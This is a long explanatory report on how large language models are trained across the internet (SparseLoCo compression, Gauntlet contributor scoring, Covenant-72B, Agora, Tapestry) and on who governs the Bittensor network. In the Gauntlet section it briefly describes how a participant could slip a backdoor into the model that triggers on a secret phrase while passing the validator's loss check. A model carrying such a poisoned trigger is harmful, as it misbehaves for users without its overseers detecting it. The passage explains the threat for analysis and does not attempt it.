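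Covenant-72B would have had the same problem. Its participants needed about 40 seconds to compute one step. At 32 bits per parameter, the gradient would have been 291 gigabytes, which takes almost six hours to upload at 110 megabits per second. Uploading it after every step would have left the chips idle more than 99% of the time.

In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed DiLoCo, a method in which each participant trains its own copy of the model for many steps and then sends only the total change. It works much like federated learning, but the participants are computing sites instead of hospitals or phones. Epoch AI reports that participants can take up to 500 steps between messages with only a small loss of quality. But each message is still as large as the model. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues,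 2025) introduced SparseLoCo, which also shrinks the messages. Covenant AI used SparseLoCo to train its model.

### One round of SparseLoCo

At the start of round t, every participant has the same model, θ(t). A round then goes as follows for participant r:

1. **Train alone.** The participant runs 30 ordinary training steps on its own share of the data and ends up with a slightly different model, θᵣ(t).
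2. **Find the difference** from the shared model: Δᵣ(t) = θ(t) − θᵣ(t). Researchers call this a pseudo-gradient, because it takes the place of a gradient in the shared update.
3. **Add what earlier rounds left out.** The participant keeps a record eᵣ(t) of changes it hasn't sent yet. It adds 95% of that record to the new difference: vᵣ(t) = Δᵣ(t) + 0.95 eᵣ(t).
4. **Keep only the largest values.** The software divides the parameters into blocks of 4,096, keeps the 64 values furthest from zero in each block, and rounds each to one of four levels, which takes 2 bits. The message is Δ̂ᵣ(t) = Q(Top-64(vᵣ(t))), where Q is the rounding.
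5. **Save the remainder** for next time: eᵣ(t+1) = vᵣ(t) − Δ̂ᵣ(t).
6. **Average.** Everyone downloads the messages of the R selected participants and makes the same update: θ(t+1) = θ(t) − α · (1/R) · ΣΔ̂ᵣ(t).

The step size α was 1 for most of the run, so the shared model moved by the average of the messages. Every participant then had the same model again and could start the next round.

Suppose a value must reach 1 to be among the 64 largest in its block, and training keeps changing one parameter by 0.3 per round. The saved amount shrinks by 5% each round before the new change is added, so it grows from 0.3 to 0.585, then 0.856, then 1.113, and the participant sends it in the fourth round. If the change were only 0.04 per round, the saved amount would never exceed 0.04/(1 − 0.95) = 0.8, so the participant would never send it. Lidin and colleagues say the method avoids losing information,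 which is true of moderate changes but not of very small ones.

In step 4, each value takes 2 bits and its position in the block takes another 12, because 2¹² = 4,096. Sending 64 values per block therefore takes 14 × 64/4,096 ≈ 0.219 bits per parameter, about 146 times less than the 32 bits of an uncompressed message. Participants also send a message only once every 30 training steps, which brings the total reduction in traffic to about 4,400-fold. Many developers send gradients at 16 bits, and compared with that, both reductions are half as large.

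The positions take up six times as much space as the values. In theory, each position could be stored in about 7.4 bits, which would raise compression to about 219 times. Lidin and colleagues found that codes close to this limit added too much work, so they kept the simple 12-bit code.

### What the compression costs

Sarfi and colleagues tested SparseLoCo on a small model with 512 million parameters, which eight workers trained on 10 billion tokens. They measured loss, the model's error in predicting text. Ordinary training reached a loss of 2.69, and DiLoCo with 15 steps between messages reached 2.76. SparseLoCo reached 2.70 when it sent about 3% of the values, and 2.74 when it sent 1.56%, the share that Covenant AI later used.

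Surprisingly, sending a few per cent of the values works better than sending all of them. Sarfi and colleagues think momentum explains this. DiLoCo keeps a running total of past updates and uses it to push the model further in recurring directions. Without this momentum, its loss rises to 2.87. SparseLoCo's record of unsent changes also retains information from past rounds, so it seems to have the same effect. In a test of this idea, DiLoCo's loss hardly changed when they gave each worker its own momentum and deleted the largest quarter of the momentum entries after every round, much as SparseLoCo removes the values it has sent.

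Picking values at random instead of by size raised the loss substantially, from 2.70 to 2.98. Rounding to 2 bits did no visible harm, but rounding to 1 bit ruined the model.

Quality falls with more participants and longer gaps between messages. When workers sent 1.56% of the values every 50 steps, the loss was 2.89 with eight workers and 3.00 with thirty-two, compared with 2.69 for ordinary training. Covenant-72B, with 30 steps between messages and up to 20 participants, was somewhere in the middle of these settings. Nobody knows exactly how much quality it lost, because training a second 72-billion-parameter model the ordinary way for comparison would have cost too much.

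### How Gauntlet chose contributors

An open run needs some way to deal with people who send rubbish, copy others or try to damage the model. Covenant AI used a system called Gauntlet, which Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, had first tried on a model with 1.2 billion parameters. A validator takes a participant's message Δ, applies a small part of it to the current model, and measures the loss L on some text D before and after:

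score = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D)

Here β is a small step size. A positive score means that the contribution improved the model's predictions of the text. Testing everyone would take too long, so in the smaller run the validator tested five participants per round. Scores also vary between rounds, even for a participant who does the same thing each time, so the validator uses only how participants rank by score and keeps a long-term rating for each, as in competitive gaming.

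All messages are public, so a lazy participant could download someone else's and resubmit it. To detect this, Gauntlet gives each participant particular data to train on and compares the score on that data with the score on random data. The validator records +1 when the score on the assigned data is better and −1 when it isn't, and keeps a running average. An honest participant should usually get +1, but a copier will get about as many of each, so the copier's average stays near zero. The final score is the long-term rating multiplied by this average, so it is also near zero for a copier.

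The validator also runs quick checks on many more participants, testing whether each one's message arrived on time and in the right format, and whether the sender's copy of the model is within about three updates of the validator's. In the 2025 version, each failure multiplies the participant's running average by 0.75, so five failures in a row cut their score by about three quarters.

The same version squares the scores before sharing out the rewards, to discourage Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as several participants. If someone splits their chips between two accounts and each gets half the score, the total reward falls by about half, because 2 × 0.5² = 0.5. But if each account still gets more than about 71% of the original score, two accounts earn more than one, so squaring doesn't rule out Sybil attacks.

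Gauntlet rewards results without checking how participants got them, so participants can use extra data or find better settings. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, the model improved faster than an ordinary comparison run for the first half of training. Lidin and colleagues took this as a sign that participants were doing more than the minimum.

Covenant AI also admits that a participant could do harm in ways the score doesn't detect, or send one very bad message before the validator can react. It limited the damage from a single message by scaling contributions to the median size, but that doesn't help much against a backdoor. An attacker could send an update that improves predictions on ordinary text and also teaches the model to misbehave when it sees a secret phrase. The validator's score wouldn't reveal the backdoor unless the test text happened to contain the phrase.

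### The finished model

Covenant-72B trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens over 6,190 rounds of around 21 minutes each, or roughly three months of continuous work. Participants submitted an average of 24.4 contributions per round, of which the validator accepted at most 20 and an average of 16.9. A few spare participants could quickly take the place of anyone who left.

At least 70 different accounts contributed over the whole run. Lidin and colleagues call this a lower bound on the number of participants, because accounts can change owners. But one owner can have several accounts, so fewer than 70 people or companies may have taken part.

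Each round had 20 minutes of computing followed by an average of 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were busy 94.5% of the time. The figure was about 82% for INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters that the start-up Prime Intellect trained over the internet in 2024. Its training used DiLoCo and sent every value in 8-bit form.

The reported connection speeds don't fit this result very well. Lidin and colleagues say each participant stayed within 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads. By the calculation above, one message is about 2 gigabytes, so uploading it would take nearly two and a half minutes and downloading 19 others would take another ten. The chips would then be busy only about 62% of the time. The numbers come much closer to matching if the limits were in megabytes per second, which are eight times larger, but participants would then have needed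 connections of about 4 gigabits per second, far faster than most homes have. Even 62% would be a huge improvement on ordinary training over the same links, but the method would be less attractive to anyone paying for chips by the hour.

Lidin and colleagues compared Covenant-72B with two models trained in ordinary data centres: Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, from 2023, and K2, a 2024 model from the open research project LLM360 (not Moonshot's Kimi K2). The scores are percentages of correct answers.

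| | Covenant-72B | K2 | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending) | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande (resolving ambiguous words) | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |

These are good results for a model trained over the internet on less data. Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model from Nous Research's Psyche network, scored 24.2 on MMLU after its first run, about what random guessing would score on four-choice questions. But Covenant-72B only roughly matches LLaMA-2, which was already old when Covenant-72B appeared, so it is far behind the current frontier.

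Covenant-72B's lead on MMLU also came from a short final phase of training. Before that phase it scored 62.5, below both of the other models. Covenant AI then trained it on about 14 billion tokens of higher-quality text, including instructions, code and mathematics, and the score rose to 67.1. These tokens made up only 1.3% of the training data. The comparison therefore depends partly on a choice of data unrelated to training over the internet. Covenant AI later trained a chat version outside the network. It was better at following instructions than the chat versions of both older models, but much worse than K2's at school mathematics problems.

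### What stayed central

Twenty participants at a time did the computing, but Covenant AI designed almost everything about the run. It chose the text, prepared it and put it online for participants to download. It also set the training schedule and changed it during the run. When fewer people took part than expected, it held the learning rate (the size of each local step) steady for 13,500 steps to allow for longer training. When progress stalled late in the run, it cut the outer step size α from 1 to 0.65. These were sensible engineering decisions, and it is hard to see how twenty participants could have made them by vote. But participants also had no way to influence what the model was good at, such as Swahili or medicine.

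A participant could have ignored the plan and trained on other data, but Gauntlet would probably have given it a lower score. The validator decided whose work counted and sent everyone a list of the messages to average. In the 2025 version of the system, the validator with the most stake supplied this list and the saved copies of the model that newcomers needed. Lidin and colleagues say that later versions could share out these jobs. Until then, whoever controls that validator can exclude rivals, favour their own accounts or let harmful updates through.

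All messages also passed through Cloudflare, an American company that rents out online storage. Each participant uploaded its messages to its own storage space there, and the others downloaded them. This made it unnecessary to connect home or office machines directly and gave every message a reliable time stamp. But a fault at Cloudflare, or a government order to the company, could have halted the run.

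Neither the validator nor Cloudflare would have been very hard to replace. Other companies offer storage that works the same way, and every participant already had a full copy of the model. If the US government had closed the storage accounts, a group of participants could have set up new ones abroad, agreed on a new validator and carried on from the last round. They would have lost some time, and perhaps the payments that had attracted them. By contrast, users could not run Fable 5 at all once Anthropic switched it off.

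The cost of taking part was probably a bigger restriction. Each participant had to hold the whole model and the extra numbers needed for training, which can together take up over a terabyte of memory. Steffen Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, puts the price of renting eight B200s at about $50 an hour, or roughly $109,000 for three months. He works on a competing project, also on Bittensor, so he has an interest in making Covenant-72B look exclusive. But it's hard to disagree with him that almost no one can join at that price, even though the run was permissionless.

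### Letting smaller machines join

A participant doesn't need the whole model if several machines hold different parts of it. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a 40-day run in 2026 that split a model this way. Pluralis, a company that organises open training runs, trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens with the help of 330 contributor machines, most of which had consumer graphics chips.

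Agora splits the model into seven stages of a few layers each, and many machines hold copies of the same stage. A coordinating program called a trainer sends a piece of text through one machine per stage, then sends the corrections back in reverse order. It gives more work to fast machines and skips any that stop responding. Machines with the same stage average a small part of their weights every 20 steps. The data passing between stages would normally be far too much for a home connection, so Pluralis found a way to make it about 100 times smaller.

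Contributors joined 669 times and left 607 times, and training continued throughout. The run got 63% as much training per unit of computing power as an ordinary H100 cluster would have. At that rate, cheap chips that would otherwise sit idle may still be worth using. But Pluralis set a minimum connection speed of 200 megabits per second, more than three times Epoch AI's figure for a typical home upload.

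Contributors no longer needed a small data centre, but Pluralis kept more control than Covenant AI had. A single service, the Authorizer, checked each newcomer's hardware and software, assigned it a stage and issued a credential that other machines would accept. Credentials expired quickly, so Pluralis could remove a machine by not renewing its credential, and the whole run would eventually have stopped without the Authorizer. Only Pluralis's own machines averaged the weights. Avraham and colleagues say that the run "was not decentralized" and that they want to remove central coordination.

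Pluralis also supplied most of the computing power for at least part of the run. A dashboard it published during the run showed 92% coming from machines the company controlled and 8% from outside contributors. This was one moment out of 40 days, so the average may have been different.

Splitting the model also helps protect the public from contributors who want to misuse it. In Covenant AI's design, every participant has a full copy before anyone has tested the finished model for dangerous abilities. That was harmless for a model at the level of LLaMA-2, but it would be a serious problem at the frontier. In Agora, no contributor holds more than one stage, and Pluralis hopes to make it impossible to extract the complete weights, so that the people who trained the model can charge for its use. The drawback is that contributors depend more on Pluralis. They can't carry on without the network,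 and only the company could put the whole model together, because its machines saved copies of the stages.

Cruz's own project, Orion-100B, shows that the method can handle larger models. His team split a 100-billion-parameter model into 16 stages and trained it on 48 separate A100s, an older Nvidia chip, in five American data centres. Training was about 65% as fast as it would have been on machines in one place. The run was not open to outsiders, and the team stopped it after two days and only 1.1 billion tokens to save money. Cruz points out that one A100 costs as little as $1.25 an hour, and that a full set of 16 costs $20 an hour, against $50 for Covenant AI's eight B200s. But the eight B200s have about three and a half times the computing power of the 16 A100s, so they cost less for the same amount of computing. The main advantage of Cruz's approach is that a person could join with a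 single chip.

### The distance to the frontier

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest models trained over the internet had used about 1,000 times less computing than the largest models overall. Covenant-72B was still in training then, and its completion left the gap about the same. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per parameter per token, so training Covenant-72B's 72.7 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens took about 4.8 × 10²³ calculations. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* implies about 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4, around 1,000 times more.

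Epoch AI found that training over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier training was growing about fivefold. At those rates, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year, and a 1,000-fold gap would take log 1,000/log 4 ≈ 5 years to close. Epoch AI's own estimate is five and a half years, but it doesn't expect the trend to last that long because a network would have to find enough chips to sustain it.

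To see how far such networks might grow, Epoch AI looked at two existing ones. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ calculations per second at its peak. A hundred days at that speed would be enough for a training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, similar to GPT-4's. Bitcoin miners own about $30 billion of equipment. The same money could buy a data centre capable of a run of 3 × 10²⁷ calculations, which would have been a frontier run in 2025.

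Folding@home is the better guide to what volunteers might give, and Bitcoin to what people might invest if the network paid well. Neither shows that the network would be good at training AI. Folding@home's computers could work on separate tasks without constantly sharing results, and Bitcoin mining chips can't train AI. The Bitcoin comparison is therefore only about money, and an AI network would first need a reward that investors trusted as much as Bitcoin.

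From these examples, Epoch AI concluded that internet training runs could become 50 to 5,000 times larger, and that the current rate of growth could last three to six years. The second conclusion looks like a mistake. At 20-fold growth a year, runs become 50 times larger in 1.3 years and 5,000 times larger in 2.8 years. The range of three to six years results from using the fourfold annual rate at which the gap shrinks. The correction makes the outlook worse, because even if internet runs grew 5,000-fold, frontier runs would grow almost 100-fold in the same 2.8 years, and internet training would still be about 20 times behind.

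Adding participants also makes training less efficient. Epoch AI reports that a DiLoCo run with eight participants needs 1.5 times as much computing power as a run with one. If every further eightfold increase multiplies the requirement by 1.5 again, 10,000 participants would need about six times as much computing power as a single data centre. This is a rough guess, because nobody has tested anything close to that number. SparseLoCo reduces this inefficiency but doesn't remove it, as the tests with thirty-two workers showed.

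The runs described so far suggest that growth slowed in 2026. The computing figures below use the same rule of thumb.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Calculations | Who could contribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Approved participants |
| Consilience, first run | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Anyone with the hardware |
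| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | Anyone the Authorizer admitted |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10²⁰ | The project's own team |

Epoch AI put the largest runs of 2025 at up to 6 × 10²³. Growth of 20 times a year would have required a run of around 10²⁵ by the end of 2026, but none of these runs comes near that. The newest entry in Pluralis' *What is Agora?* is a 13-billion-parameter model from September 2026, but it was a test of new software and used only 62 billion tokens. Its main advance was letting machines pass data directly to each other instead of through central trainers. Progress in 2026 was mostly in who could take part and how well the software handled them, and much less in scale.

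Epoch AI counted the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s worldwide, less than 2% of them in the largest data centre. Many are probably idle for part of the day. But five American companies own most of the world's AI computing power, and they have little reason to lend it to a competitor. They can also use distributed training themselves and keep control of the model. Epoch AI has sketched how one developer could link data centres with 4,800 kilometres of fibre-optic cable to train a single model on 10 gigawatts of power, a run about 100 times larger than Grok 4's.

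The internet may be better suited to reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts many problems and software adjusts it towards the attempts that scored well. Machines can make these attempts separately, using a slightly outdated copy of the model, so slow links matter less. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 this way, starting from an existing 32-billion-parameter model and using more than 800 machines to produce the attempts. These machines used four times as much computing as those that updated the model. This method distributes a growing part of AI development, but somebody still has to supply the original model. Prime Intellect trained its next and larger model, INTELLECT-3, in a central cluster, which suggests that even a company committed to distributed training finds it easier to use a data centre when one is available.

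Epoch AI thinks training over the internet is technically possible at frontier scale but unlikely to reach it this decade, and the 2026 runs support that view. Internet training could still produce useful open models some way behind the frontier, which would matter more if Moonshot, Meta and other developers stopped publishing theirs. It would also make regulation that relies on monitoring large data centres less effective.

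### A consortium instead of volunteers

Governments and universities could contribute more computing power than hobbyists, and they have data that they can't or won't hand over. The AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition of more than 200 organisations, wants to bring them together. In the Alliance's *Project Tapestry*, chief science adviser Yann LeCun complains that open-weight models are everywhere but "almost no one shapes the process" of making them. The project's members would train a shared model without sharing their sensitive data, and each would have the right to build its own version.

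The design is close to federated learning, with a central core that combines the members' weights. According to AI Alliance's *The week AI sovereignty became an engineering discipline*, Dean Wampler of IBM, who works on the project, said that differences in hardware and merging updates are hard problems. He also warned that a shared model could memorise private data. Some of that data could then leak through the weights, even if members never share the data itself.

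The first results came out on 1 September 2026, from four sites in India, Australia and the United States. Training continued when a site lost its connection. Halving the number of merges, with the total amount of training unchanged, made the result about a third worse, which is a problem for a project whose members have slow links between them. The Indian site had faster hardware than the Australian one, so it finished first and took in only a couple of its partner's updates. In a run with many members, the best-equipped could end up shaping the model while learning little from the rest. The trial also tested whether training on local cultural material would give a model local values. The training changed the model's answers to surveys but did not significantly change its behaviour in open-ended use.

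Tapestry would avoid some of Covenant AI's problems. Its members are known institutions, so one participant can't easily pose as many, and legal agreements can partly replace Gauntlet's scoring. A member government could also contribute a national data centre, which no volunteer can. However, several members might still answer to the same government or rent from the same cloud company.

The AI Alliance says that no single authority will control a run, but it acknowledges that the arrangement has a centre, summing it up as "Decentralized contribution, centralized integration, trusted governance". Whoever runs the core would decide how to combine the updates and how much weight to give each member's, as the validator did for Covenant-72B. Members could at least argue about those decisions in a formal body, if they set one up before the model becomes valuable. The Alliance plans to train a small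 model from scratch by the end of 2026 and to attempt one at frontier scale no earlier than the summer of 2027, if its members can find enough chips, data and money.

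## Bittensor: who governs a decentralised AI network

The Bittensor network hosted the training of Covenant-72B, and Covenant AI used the network's tokens to pay the people who trained the model. The company left Bittensor in April 2026, weeks after the model had drawn attention to the network from well outside the cryptocurrency world. Its founder, Sam Dare, said that one man controlled the network and that its decentralisation was theatre. Outsiders can check much of this claim because Bittensor publishes its transactions, its code and most of its rules.

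### How scores become pay

Jacob Steeves and Ala Shaabana founded Bittensor in 2019. The network creates a token called TAO and uses it to pay for AI work. It has 128 subnets, each for one kind of work, such as writing text, generating images or training a model. Each subnet has up to 256 participants (Maymin, 2026, *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets*). Miners do the work and validators score it. The subnet's owner, usually the team that created it, defines the task and tells validators how to judge it. Miners get 41% of the subnet's pay, validators and the people who lend them stake get another 41%, and the owner gets 18%. Since December 2025 the network has created 0.5 TAO every 12 seconds, or 3,600 a day, worth about $1.2 million in March 2026.

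A validator might overrate a miner that it secretly owns, so the software limits how much any score can count. Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, set out the rule. Every 360 blocks, or 72 minutes, the software finds a ceiling for each miner j:

W̄ⱼ = the highest score w such that validators with at least half of the stake gave miner j a score of w or more

This is a median that counts stake instead of heads. The software cuts any higher score down to the ceiling and adds up the results, weighted by each validator's share of the stake, Sᵢ:

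Rⱼ = Σ Sᵢ · min(Wᵢⱼ, W̄ⱼ)

Here Wᵢⱼ is the score that validator i gave. Each miner's pay is proportional to its Rⱼ.

Suppose a subnet has one good miner and one poor one. One large holder owns the poor miner and scores it 1 and the good miner 0. All the other validators are honest and score the good miner 0.8 and the poor one 0.2.

| Large holder's stake | Its scores | Good miner's pay | Poor miner's pay |
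|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Honest | 80% | 20% |
| 40% | Dishonest | 71% | 29% |
| 52% | Dishonest | 0% | 100% |

With 40% of the stake, the holder can't raise the poor miner's ceiling above 0.2, because the validators with the other 60% scored that miner no higher. It can only do some damage by withholding its own score from the good miner. With 52%, the holder can raise the poor miner's ceiling to 1 and lower the good miner's to 0, so the honest validators' scores of 0.8 have no effect.

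The honest validators lose money too. Each validator earns a share of the pay of the miners it backed, in proportion to its stake times its score. In the last row, the large holder therefore receives 0.52/(0.52 + 0.48 × 0.2), or 84%, of the validators' pay once the running averages have caught up. The others could earn more by copying its scores. The median protects well against a dishonest minority, but it gives a holder with most of the stake almost complete control over pay.

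### How much stake the largest wallets held

Lui and Sun measured that distribution from public records of all 64 subnets active between March 2023 and February 2025. They counted 121,567 wallets, the accounts that hold tokens. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held about 90% of the stake and received about 24% of the rewards. In over half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets together held a majority of the stake.

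They also compared rewards with stake and performance. Among validators, the correlation between stake and reward was mostly between 0.80 and 0.95, which is unsurprising in a system that pays validators for stake. More worryingly, miners' rewards correlated much more strongly with their own stake (0.50 to 0.80) than with the score for how much validators trusted their work (0.10 to 0.30).

The 90% figure somewhat overstates the concentration. Some subnets in the study had over 10,000 wallets, far more than could take part at once, so the count must include many miners who had already left. Miners also don't vote on scores. Among validators alone, the richest 1% held a median of 66%. The validators' median Herfindahl index was 0.06, the same as for about 17 validators with equal holdings.

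Daily snapshots avoid most of the problem with departed wallets. In those, forming a majority still typically took only 1% to 2% of wallets, or about three to five wallets in a subnet of 256.

One person can control several wallets, so the true concentration may be higher. But a validator's stake also includes tokens delegated by other people, who can move them if they dislike how it votes. Lui and Sun work at FLock.io, another decentralised AI company, so they may have an interest in a result unflattering to Bittensor, but anyone can repeat their calculations from the public data.

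A proposed remedy is to ignore any stake above the 88th percentile, which would raise the share of wallets needed for a majority to around 20%. A large holder could get round this by splitting its stake across many wallets (a Sybil attack), provided it could get each one a place on the subnet.

The data end on 12 February 2025, the day before a major redesign. Until then, the 64 largest validators had decided how to divide new TAO among the subnets. The redesign gave each subnet its own token and based the division on the market prices of those tokens. This took the decision away from the validators, but a market also gives the most influence to whoever has the most money.

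Bittensor's *Root Reborn* (2026) reports that in July 2026, 48.7% of all TAO sat on the root network, where holders back a validator without choosing a subnet. It says that when holders delegate there, "stake gravitates to size, and size compounds". Because the paper doesn't give the number of holders, this later figure is less direct than Lui and Sun's estimate and can't replace it. But the paper gives no reason to think that the redesign solved the problem.

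### Three keys

Stake determines who gets paid, but not who changes the rules. Bittensor's *Governance* (2024) describes two bodies that had to agree on a change. The Triumvirate, three employees of the Opentensor Foundation, proposed changes, and the Senate, which represented the validators with the most stake, had to approve them by a majority. According to Taostats, a site that tracks the network, the Senate had twelve seats, and each member needed over 2% of all stake. Even on paper, then, large holders could block a change but not propose one.

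By the middle of 2026 the Senate no longer existed. Bittensor's *Governance*, the current version of the rules, says that "there is no on-chain voting today" and that developers have removed the Senate's code. The Triumvirate holds sudo, the permission to run any command. Blockworks' *Bittensor Token Transparency Filing* says that two of the three keys are enough to pause or upgrade the chain, and that the foundation hasn't revealed who holds them.

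The Nakamoto coefficient for changing Bittensor's rules is 2, however many miners and validators the network has. It may be only 1, because the three key-holders have the same employer, who could tell them all what to sign.

The Rao Foundation runs the machines that add new blocks to the chain, and nobody else can add blocks without approval. A court order to the foundation could therefore stop all payments on the network, much as a letter to Anthropic stopped Fable 5. The miners' computers and models would still work, but Bittensor would have no way to pay for using them.

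The Rao Foundation's *RaoFoundation/subtensor v448*, the notes for an August 2026 upgrade, provides one useful check by publishing the exact code before the Triumvirate signs, so anyone can rebuild it and compare the result with the published version. An automated system must also approve the upgrade with its own key. This makes it hard to hide a change, but users who dislike a visible change have no vote. They can sell their tokens, or copy the open-source code and start a rival network if they can persuade miners and investors to join.

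### The July 2024 theft

Bittensor's foundation used such central power to respond to a theft in July 2024. In May an attacker had used leaked login details to publish a fake version of Bittensor's official software, which sent users' private keys to the attacker. The attacker began emptying their wallets on 2 July. The foundation's timeline, reported in The Block's *Bittensor identifies vulnerability behind $8 million exploit in post-mortem* (2024), puts the first thefts at 7:06pm UTC. The foundation noticed unusual transfers at 7:26, and at 7:41 it put the validating machines behind a firewall, in what it called safe mode, which stopped all transactions. By then the attacker had taken about 32,000 TAO, worth $8 million.

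The halt came too late for the people already robbed, but it stopped the attacker from emptying more wallets that night and froze any stolen tokens still on the chain. It also gave some warning to people whose keys had leaked. However, they could move their tokens to safety only after the chain restarted, when the attacker could use the same keys again.

A smaller intervention had already saved some of the money. Manifold's *Bittensor PyPi Hack* (2024), an account by a company that builds on Bittensor, describes how the attacker tried to take tokens out through a bridge, a service that converts TAO into a token on Ethereum. The first 3,000 TAO got through. Manifold and the bridge's operators closed the bridge at 7:31, ten minutes before the general halt, and the attacker, not knowing it was closed, sent it another 10,000 TAO.

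The halt harmed everyone else too. When The Block reported on it, no transaction had gone through for about 35 hours, and the price of TAO had fallen by 15% in that time. People who kept tokens in their own wallets couldn't send them to an exchange to sell.

On balance, users were probably better off because someone could act within minutes, while a vote of token holders would have taken far too long. But part of the benefit came from closing one exit, the bridge, which affected far fewer people. The attack itself worked through a single point of failure, since one leaked login was enough to put malicious code into software that users trusted as official.

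Someone could use the same firewall just as effectively to freeze a rival's money or obey an unjust order. Bittensor could reduce that danger by making any halt expire after about a day unless a wider group renewed it.

### Covenant AI leaves

Covenant AI ran three subnets: Templar for training models from scratch, Basilica for computing power, and Grail for later stages of training. Dare announced its departure late on 9 April 2026 US time (10 April UTC). The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports the main accusation, that Steeves kept effective control of the Triumvirate and made changes whenever he liked.

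Dare also accused Steeves of suspending payments to Covenant AI's subnets, taking away the company's power to moderate its own chat channels, declaring its infrastructure obsolete, and selling tokens conspicuously to pressure it. TAO fell from $338 to $285 within two hours.

The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) summarises the posts in which Steeves replied the next day. He said he couldn't suspend payments and had only sold some of his tokens in the three subnets, which he said weren't running. The sales came to less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He admitted temporarily stopping Dare from deleting posts that he called honest criticism, but said Dare had remained a moderator. He said he didn't know what the complaint about infrastructure meant, and he didn't respond to the accusation that he controlled the Triumvirate.

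Dare had a financial interest in the timing. *The Bittensor Schism*, published by TAO Daily, an outlet that covers the Bittensor community, cites public records of two transfers from Dare's wallets within hours of the statement. The transfers, of 34,700 and 2,506 TAO, were worth about $10 million in total. Many users called this a rug pull, in which a founder cashes out and abandons investors. Fish, who owns another subnet, said that Steeves had built the first versions of Templar and Grail and given Dare the key to Templar for free.

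### What the public record can show

Anyone can use the blockchain to check that Dare sold, roughly when and for how much, and how much Steeves sold. A command from the Triumvirate to cut off Covenant AI would also have left a trace there, but the reports in The Block and TAO Daily don't cite one. The German outlet BTC-Echo noted at the time that nobody had independently confirmed Dare's allegations.

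But Steeves could reduce the subnets' pay without a special command. Maymin, who co-owns a project on Bittensor, explains that from November 2025 a subnet's share of new TAO depended on how much TAO people staked there minus how much they withdrew. If other people stake a net 50 TAO one day and one large holder withdraws 80, the subnet's flow for that day is −30. The formula averages these flows, and each day's weight halves every 30 days, so a single day counts for only about 2.3% of the result. A holder would have to sell a lot, or keep selling, to cut a subnet's pay severely.

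Steeves may therefore be right that he had no privileges beyond those of other TAO holders, and Dare may also be right that Steeves's sales hurt the subnets. Even if all holders have the same right to trade, the founder has more power than most because he has large holdings and the public watches what he sells.

No blockchain record could settle the other questions. The chain shows which keys signed an upgrade, but not whether the keyholders were following someone else's instructions. It also doesn't show why Steeves sold, or whether the messages Dare deleted from a chat channel were abuse or fair criticism.

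Steeves later acknowledged that Bittensor was not decentralised in the way Bitcoin is, and that he and a small group of trusted engineers decided its direction. He wrote this in a June essay on the network's future, which TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor’s Roadmap to a 1,000-Year Intelligence Federation* summarises (Const is his online name). His acknowledgement supports Dare's general point about control, but it doesn't show that Steeves had used that control to punish Covenant AI.

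The word "theatre" also implies pretence, and the evidence for that is mixed. In February, two months before the dispute, a preview of Bittensor's documentation had called the project "operationally centralized", so the developers weren't hiding this from people who read the documentation. But as BTC-Echo pointed out, Bittensor's charter promised to actively prevent centralised control, and investors were more likely to have heard that promise.

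Dare was also criticising a kind of control that Covenant AI itself had exercised over the training of Covenant-72B. The company was able to leave with its models and research, while holders of its subnets' tokens took the loss.

### Buying out an owner

Covenant AI's exit exposed a gap in Bittensor's rules. The network had no procedure for replacing a subnet's owner, so an owner could leave and still collect 18% of the subnet's pay, according to TAO Daily's *Bittensor community presses Const on the conviction upgrade*. On the night Covenant AI announced its exit, Steeves promised that subnet ownership would in future depend on locking up tokens. The developer gztensor (2025) had put this idea up for discussion nine months earlier in *BIT-0011*.

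Someone who locks up a subnet's tokens gradually gains "conviction", Bittensor's measure of commitment, and enough of it can win them ownership of the subnet. *The V431 Upgrade* (Arbos, 2026) announced that this had taken effect in July for subnets more than a year old. At first, ownership went to whoever had the most conviction once everyone's combined total passed 10% of the subnet's tokens. A later upgrade accidentally made takeovers cheaper. In August, Bittensor's *Conviction Normalization* (2026) raised the threshold to 18% of eligible tokens, which a challenger must hold through a single key.

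A challenger also has to wait. With a permanent lock on a fraction L of the tokens, conviction after t days is:

conviction = L · (1 − e^(−t/43))

Someone who locks 20% of the tokens needs 99 days to reach 18%. Locking 25% shortens this to 55 days. The owner can watch the whole time. Because the owner's locks count immediately, an owner with enough tokens can end the challenge at any point by locking more than the challenger.

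Bittensor put the median cost of a takeover at 3,915 TAO, or about $740,000 at the late July price, across the 88 subnets old enough to qualify. In 21 of them, nobody could buy enough tokens from the subnet's market at any price. No challenger was ahead of the owner in any subnet. Manifold Labs' *Conviction Will Be Quiet* had predicted that most challenges wouldn't be worth trying under the easier 10% rule.

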